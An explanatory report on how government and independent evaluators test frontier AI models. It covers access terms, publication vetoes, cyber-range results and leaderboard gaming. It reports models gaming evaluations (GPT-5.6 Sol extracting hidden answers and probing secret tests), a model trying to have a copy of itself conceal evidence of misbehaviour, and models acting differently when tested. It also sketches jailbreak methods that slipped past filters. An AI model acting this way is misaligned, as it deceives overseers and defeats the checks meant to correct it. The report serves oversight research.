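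These accounts leave out most of what Alder would want to negotiate, including any minimum testing period, any obligation to supply the final version of a model, and the circumstances in which a company may withdraw. They also don't show which requests for access companies have turned down.

### Control over the report

AISI wants enough time to report its findings to the developer before launch. It gives this feedback without any guarantee that it is accurate.

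AISI then aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Neither its statement of approach nor its account of early lessons states whether a developer may comment on a draft, ask for changes or stop publication. As described earlier, OpenAI's agreements with outside testers require its written approval before they publish. OpenAI and AISI do not mention in their accounts of working together whether the institute has accepted such a clause. The published record therefore does not show whether a developer has the right to block an AISI report.

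The exception for proprietary information could matter a great deal. If AISI found that Alder's filter ignores messages in a certain format, Alder might call the filter's design a trade secret and ask AISI to cut the finding. The request could be fair, or it could be an attempt to hide an embarrassing mistake. AISI would have to decide which while hoping to receive Alder's next model.

AISI does publish results that are unfavourable to developers. In February 2026 it described an automated technique for breaking the best-defended AI systems. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI therefore either had no veto over that report or chose not to use one.

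Readers can't tell from a published report what AISI left out. In October 2024 the institute said it had reported test results for four models, and a few weeks later officials said it had tested 16. Much of that gap has innocent explanations. Some reports were still in preparation, some results were probably dull, and others would have helped criminals. AISI has since published a good deal more, including its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, which drew on two years of tests. UK government officials said they wanted that report to improve public understanding and inform policy. A report on general trends is less useful for finding out whether a particular company ignored a warning about a particular model.

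### Repairs to safeguards

The best evidence that AISI's tests make products safer comes from its work with OpenAI. From May 2025 until GPT-5's release that August, the two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of its product, corrected how it enforced some policies, and trained some filters further. It also fixed configuration faults that had let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI did not publish a list matching each report to a repair, so readers cannot infer the number of faults fixed from the number of reports.

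According to OpenAI, AISI believed that the whole system had become substantially stronger. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked across many requests, and they set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded. This was a better test than asking whether anyone could break the system at all, because it also measured how likely an attacker was to be caught.

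Anthropic reported similar work on the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Besides the weaknesses described in the previous section, government testers found that they could disguise dangerous requests by using ciphers and by splitting the requests into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic used the findings to improve its filters. The testers made some of these discoveries after deployment. Anthropic credited the two institutes jointly, so AISI's share of the discoveries is again unclear.

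These repairs become less effective over time. AISI's automated technique for breaking strong defences appeared five months after both companies published their accounts. This is a good reason to prefer ongoing work to a single test before launch, as OpenAI also concluded.

However, close cooperation can create a conflict of interest. If AISI spends three months helping Alder rebuild its filters and then evaluates them, it is partly judging its own work. An evaluator could reduce this problem by assigning the final test to a team that took no part in the repairs.

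### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attacker must complete 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving as it approached that limit. It did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site.

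AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI had first reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

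| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, figure given in May | 3 of 10 | not completed |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still come out this far ahead by chance almost one time in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it much more likely that the improvement is real. The difference between 2 and 3 successes for GPT-5.5 means very little.

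Both sets of results are for models with the same product name, so they also give a measured example of how much a model can change after an early test.

If an attacker could keep trying, a 30% success rate would give about an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). At a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the security team and make the other four less likely to succeed. AISI's range had no security team and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

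### Zero Energy

AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate route for the attacker to find. The model received one goal, to gain administrative control of the network's research section, and no hints.

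AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Headlines emphasised the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

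AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian he had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

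The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders to notice the intrusion and respond. AISI had also disabled a standard Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in setting up the network gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. The results therefore show what the models could do from inside a network, but not whether they could have got in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

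In other ways the simulation may have been harder than real life. Most companies have old, unpatched machines and employees who can be tricked, but Zero Energy had neither. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

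AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That reasonably describes the models' abilities, but the danger to the public could be lower than the findings suggest, because it also depends on the safeguards and defenders that the test removed.

### From a test score to a release decision

Suppose Alder's model had these results. The score alone would not tell the company whether to release it.

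If Alder planned to let anyone download the model, the result would be close to decisive, because people who have a copy can often remove its safeguards. If customers could reach the model only through Alder's servers, much would depend on how well Alder's filters worked and how quickly it spotted misuse, and Alder would need a separate test of both. It might reasonably give the model to security firms first, so they could find and repair weaknesses before criminals had anything similar. In either case, Alder would also have to protect its own copy from theft, because thieves could use the model without the filters.

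OpenAI applies its own threshold, and says a model counts as "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy tests a similar ability, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's decision to rate both of them "Critical". But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September, about three months before the public had this evidence to judge the release.

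Companies have also responded differently to similar scores. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. GPT-5.5 did about as well on several of AISI's tests, and OpenAI launched it. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that sceptics cite the absence of a cyber catastrophe after that launch as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated. That absence is some evidence against the claim that any model with such a score will cause disaster once it is on sale. It is much weaker evidence that the ability was harmless, because OpenAI's safeguards may have prevented attacks and victims often don't know what tools an intruder used.

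Holding a model back may delay the spread of its abilities only briefly. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by four to six months, and expected some with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. He advised organisations to repair known weaknesses within hours and to review any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier. AISI's results can help organisations prepare even when they do not change a developer's mind.

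### Independence from developers and government

AISI is publicly funded and does not depend on fees from the companies it tests. Its initial funding was £100 million, far more than its American counterpart has received. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented AISI's researchers as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. AISI has argued that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they are independent and free of such conflicts.

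AISI doesn't depend on developers for money, but it still needs access to their models. A developer unhappy with a report could send the next model late, or without the documents and special versions that make deep testing possible, and would not have to explain why. The Gemini 2.5 Pro episode showed that a large company could leave AISI out before a launch and still sign a new agreement with it nine months later.

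AISI has some bargaining power. It can test a model after public release, so a company that refuses early access may only postpone a bad result. It can also draw on secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack, which was one of the UK government's reasons for founding it. Jack Clark, who had found early testing difficult in 2024, later called outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem".

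Staff links are harder to assess. In its first months AISI recruited leaders from DeepMind, and it has since done joint research with Anthropic. Few people outside the leading companies know how to test these models, so a rule against hiring from them would leave AISI with much weaker staff. But former employees bring the same kind of conflict of interest that Collin Burns brought to the American centre. AISI's account of its early lessons explains how it limits access to confidential material but does not mention whether former employees help test their old company's models. AISI could publish a rule on this with little effort.

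AISI cannot block a release, and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that turning it into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Companies are probably more candid with a tester that can't punish them. OpenAI might not have given AISI its unfinished safeguards if AISI could have stopped a launch because of faults in them. But a separate body could have the power to block releases and use AISI's findings as evidence, much as a court relies on a forensic laboratory. AISI would then need a legal right to access the models, because companies would stop volunteering them.

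The government has its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. New Statesman (2023) reported in June that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had highlighted the number of AI companies opening offices in Britain and said this put the country in a good position to shape standards. A minister who wants a company to open an office would not welcome a harsh report about its product. There is no public evidence that ministers have suppressed such a report, and AISI published alarming cyber results in 2026, which suggests that it can publish bad news.

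Ministers also have an interest in the voluntary scheme looking successful. When a UK Parliament committee asked Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, whether to expect an AI bill that session, she said no and pointed to the "landmark agreement" on pre-deployment testing. A later government promised legislation that would have put AISI on a legal footing, but a science minister has since said that testing could stay voluntary, according to MLex's *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*. If companies were refusing AISI's requests, publishing the refusals would weaken the government's case for not legislating.

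AISI could remove much of this suspicion by publishing, after each major launch, the dates on which it requested and received the model. This would reveal no trade secrets and would let Parliament see whether the companies were keeping their promises.

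## Independent evaluators working by agreement with developers

Private organisations also test models by agreement with the companies that build them. METR and Apollo Research are the best known. They can't offer a developer secret information about weapons, and they have no government backing if a company refuses to work with them, so what they learn and publish depends largely on their contracts.

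### What the contract covers

An evaluator's contract with a developer may cover early checkpoints, which OpenAI has let outsiders test since GPT-4. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026, with pre-release checkpoints, according to its *Scheming research*. Testing a series of checkpoints can show when an unwanted behavior appeared in training, which testing only the final model can't.

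Evaluators also want access to the model's reasoning. Many recent models write out a chain of thought before answering, and companies often withhold the raw text from customers. Suppose Alder's model behaves perfectly in a test because it has detected that it is being tested. An evaluator who saw only the answers would record good behaviour, but the reasoning would reveal that the result can't be trusted. Alder has a commercial reason to refuse access, because a competitor could train its own model on the raw reasoning.

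The time developers give outside evaluators varies widely. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, according to METR's *Updates*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that July, the outside investigators got six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

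In return, evaluators promise secrecy. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a closed group of METR's staff may see. Companies have some reason to worry about leaks. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

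METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It is funded mainly by donations and refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies, according to its About page. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million. However, AI companies give METR significant free use of models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It could probably afford to pay for some of this use, but it can't buy access to a model that a company hasn't released. Apollo has a different possible conflict of interest because it offers a monitoring product, Watcher, and a company it evaluates might also be a potential customer.

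### What METR could see and publish about GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. METR used both through OpenAI's servers and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding tool, for outside assessors, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. It shared results from other benchmarks and told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

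As in OpenAI's other agreements with testers, METR was bound to secrecy and needed the company's approval to publish, in this case from its communications and legal team. Both sides informally understood that the reviewers would check for confidential information and would not try to change the conclusions. METR said the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR could freely publish any part of the work that relied only on information that had since become public.

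OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR disclosed this to its readers and warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The informal understanding seems to have held on this occasion, but METR could not have enforced it if OpenAI had changed its mind. OpenAI would have been most tempted to do so over a finding that threatened a launch. A check for trade secrets also does not seem to need the communications team.

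### One model, three time horizons

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is different from how long the model can keep running.

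The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model's predicted success rate is 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it slipped code into its interim submissions to get information about the secret tests METR would use to score its work. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

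How an evaluator counts cheating can change the measured time horizon. Suppose Alder's model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 20%, so the time horizon must be shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, and the horizon must be longer. If the evaluator excludes the six cheating attempts, the rate is 50%, which puts the horizon at exactly 16 hours, but based on only four attempts.

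METR got these results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, about five and a half years of full-time work, so the remaining data could barely set an upper limit.

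All three rules have problems. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting it as success gives credit for a different skill, since finding a hole in a test doesn't show that the model can do a week of ordinary software work. Discarding the attempts is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do honestly. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding them makes it look more capable than it is. METR also found that the discarded attempts included all its data on several of the most informative long tasks.

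METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Reporting only the first would have placed the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, by Transformer's comparison, while reporting only the last would have suggested an enormous leap. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a second evaluator could get a different number using the same tasks and scoring rule.

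METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Since its own measurement had failed, it relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but someone who read nothing else would assume that it came from an outside test, when part of the evidence came from OpenAI.

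METR also took some comfort from the model's bad behaviour, reasoning that because OpenAI had caught and reported fairly obvious cheating and concealment, it would probably notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This argument seems weaker than METR's point about capabilities, because clumsy misbehaviour is the easiest kind to catch. METR itself wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, since they might have learned to avoid detection, and that an ordinary test before release can't settle the question.

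### Competitors as evaluators

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each company used its own tests and published its own findings that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of these models had already been released. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with testing.

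Anthropic placed the models in simulated high-stakes situations, often with long conversations. According to VentureBeat, it argued that companies should exchange information about such tests because no single team could think of all the useful scenarios. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4, meaning that it behaved more as its developers intended. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke false answers, which reduced errors but made them less helpful.

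A competitor has some advantages as an evaluator. It already employs people who know how to test these models, pays its own costs, and doesn't depend on the other company's permission to stay in business. But it profits if customers think badly of the other product. Anthropic's finding about o3 is more believable than most because Anthropic had nothing to gain by ranking a rival's model above its own.

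The two companies also had a reason to go easy on each other. If OpenAI had published a harsh report on Claude, Anthropic could have published an equally harsh one on OpenAI's models the same day, so both might have preferred mild reports. Outsiders can't rule out that the companies held back, though both did publish unflattering results. The public could check some of the work, because anyone could buy access to the same models.

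The exchange is poor evidence about testing before release. Neither company had a launch at stake, and a competitor that saw an unreleased model would learn the model's capabilities early enough to change its own plans. Alder would need to trust a competitor a great deal to accept that, and competition authorities might also take an interest.

### Evaluators inside the company

Tests just before release also come too late for some risks. Companies use their most capable models internally before selling them, and METR argued in January 2025 that a model could be dangerous during that time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR ran a trial that did not depend on release dates. Each participating company provided its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then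 a public report, which could include confidential information only if the companies had cleared it.

METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's reports on its own risks. For a METR review in 2025, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, the company let METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages left out of the public version, and it answered more than two dozen questions.

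On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan immediately, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it.

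The negotiations over publication were difficult. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to a source quoted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries evaluators who also work with its competitors could leak the design. Anthropic will generally try to share design details when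 there is a strong reason, after internal approval. The six also don't share their work with colleagues at METR, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risk levels, incidents or company practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories they agreed on in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text. These terms are much better for readers than the ones that applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR can now alert the public if a company tries to hide an embarrassing finding.

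Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights than METR. The company plans three tiers of access, with METR in the third. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators will get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and has begun talks with Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

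OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help debug training runs. Goodfire will publish its discoveries, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it will act more as a consultant than as an inspector.

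According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has happened while OpenAI was using the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming, so it will be assessing a problem it has helped the company address.

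Apollo will publish two reports and can describe the limits on its work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The terms also restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations. Suppose an engineer at Alder told an evaluator working under the same terms that someone had switched off a monitoring system for a week. The evaluator could publish this only if Alder formally confirmed it or the evaluator established it independently. If Alder refused to confirm it, the evaluator could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but if the records were incomplete, the public might never learn that the system had been switched off.

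| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | six people | six people for four months |
| What the company can withhold | customer data, privileged legal material and model design | information whose release is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
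| Publication | no veto on findings; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | two reports; redactions whose effects Apollo can explain; limits on using conversations |

Several researchers said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

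Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, noted that the company had admitted in a footnote that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the terms fell short of employee-level access. This seems right, since an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no access to the company's main messaging system would struggle to do the job.

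### Proposed minimum terms

Each evaluator now negotiates separately, so a company can offer one six weeks and another six days. Several groups have proposed minimum terms. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It said evaluators should ideally be able to use a company's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying the same questions would.

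The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets conditions for such testing, covering independence, access and transparency. A shared standard could especially help small evaluators. If Alder demanded the right to block a report, a small evaluator could point to the standard instead of arguing the case alone, and readers could ask whether a published test had met it. Alder could still look for a less strict evaluator, so the standard would only be effective if customers or governments noticed the difference.

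AVERI, a non-profit led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants outside audits of whole companies. Brundage and colleagues' paper on auditing defines four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. On that scale, the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation would rank near the bottom at best, because METR depended on OpenAI for much of its information and could not verify all of it.

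Developers prefer more flexible terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) agrees that outside assessments can add expertise and independence of method, but it recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when they are appropriate.

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. In addition to running their own tests, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

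The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an existing model that meets certain conditions. The second is when the company has searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

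Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. Repeating a full evaluation after every minor update would waste scarce specialists' time, and a developer shouldn't have to wait indefinitely when no suitable evaluator is available. But Alder would make the first judgement about whether its new model was as safe as the old one, which is one of the things an outside evaluator would be best placed to check. Alder could also easily abuse the second exception by offering terms so poor that no good evaluator applied. Regulators could reduce both problems by examining Alder's reasons, because the code requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office any reports from external evaluators or justify having none. The public may still see only a summary.

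### Dependence on access

Like AISI, these evaluators have to maintain a working relationship with the companies they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

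Gyges made this charge a month before Anthropic published its terms, which partly answer it. The terms let METR publish unfavourable conclusions without Anthropic's permission. But Anthropic chose METR, and it can still send the team home or decline to renew the arrangement. A bank has no such power over the government supervisors in its offices, to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators. Anthropic has acknowledged the comparison is imperfect.

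The usual reply to concerns about conflicts of interest is that evaluators need to protect their reputations. METR's reports are useful only if people trust them, and its donors would presumably leave if it started saying whatever the companies wanted. This is a serious restraint, but it is weaker when outsiders are unlikely to notice that an evaluator has been too lenient with a company.

Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether to soften a harsh finding. Publishing it in full raises the chance of losing access by *p*, and losing access would do the evaluator harm *L*. If it softens the finding, outsiders will find out with probability *q*, which would do harm *R* to its reputation. An evaluator acting only out of self-interest would soften the finding whenever *pL* is greater than *qR*. If *p* is 20% and *q* is 5%, the harm to its reputation would have to be more than four times the harm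 from losing access for it to publish in full. This calculation ignores that people at METR presumably also care about the truth for its own sake, but friendships with company staff could lead them to soften findings without intending to.

Fixed publication terms mainly raise *q*. If an evaluator can publish its evidence, other researchers can check whether the conclusions follow from it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes the related argument that the public shouldn't have to rely on the private judgement of evaluators, however honest, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

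METR's recent work on Anthropic shows what an evaluator can tell the public when it has access to a developer's evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of Anthropic's report as less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a statement that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without most of the evidence behind it, but METR still told readers about a difference between the two versions that they could not have discovered themselves.

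Other evidence suggests that METR will publish awkward facts. It reported new vulnerabilities in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it told readers of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that OpenAI could have blocked parts of it. METR has also been modest about its role for years. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit, because the work was done under non-disclosure agreements and did not provide meaningful oversight.

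None of these disclosures threatened a launch, however, so they provide little evidence of what METR would do if an honest report might cost a company months of sales. Like AISI, METR can also test a model after release without the developer's help. But of the 15 evaluation reports it lists, it produced three without any company involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company. METR may also not fully meet this standard, because it uses free tokens from AI companies for its everyday research and engineering. It could address this by paying for all model use outside evaluations. Losing access is harder to guard against, because an evaluator can't buy a replacement. A developer could guarantee access to, for example, its next three major models, whatever the evaluator wrote about the first.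 The evaluator would then have much less to lose from a harsh report until the guarantee was about to expire.

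## Chatbot Arena: private tests and selective publication

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by how much its users like their answers. A developer can test many unreleased versions of a model there and leave most of the scores unpublished, whereas METR and similar evaluators negotiate over what they may publish about one model. The site began in 2023 as a university project run by a group called LMSYS. It later became a company, LMArena, and is now called Arena.

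### From votes to scores

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. She votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. In the paper *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues present these comparisons as a way to measure the preferences of a large and varied group of users.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings, which gives each model a score so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other. If models A and B have scores *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, and we leave ties aside, then

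probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it 64% of the time. With a 10-point lead it should win only 51.4% of the time, which few users would notice, but 10 points can move a model up several places. A model's rank can also depend on very few votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research from MIT and IBM in which removing two votes out of 57,477 changed which model ranked first.

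### What Singh and colleagues found

In March 2024, LMSYS published a policy that let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels (LMSYS, 2024). The leaderboard listed only models the public could use, so if a developer tested a version and dropped it, its score stayed private.

A year later, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers had used this arrangement. They combined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Because the public records left out private tests, they also collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. In these, they asked the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them.

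*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, all in the month before the company released Llama 4. It counted ten from Google and seven from Amazon. A separate leaderboard for models that interpret images had 16 more from Meta, for a total of 43. The paper's conference abstract adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place.

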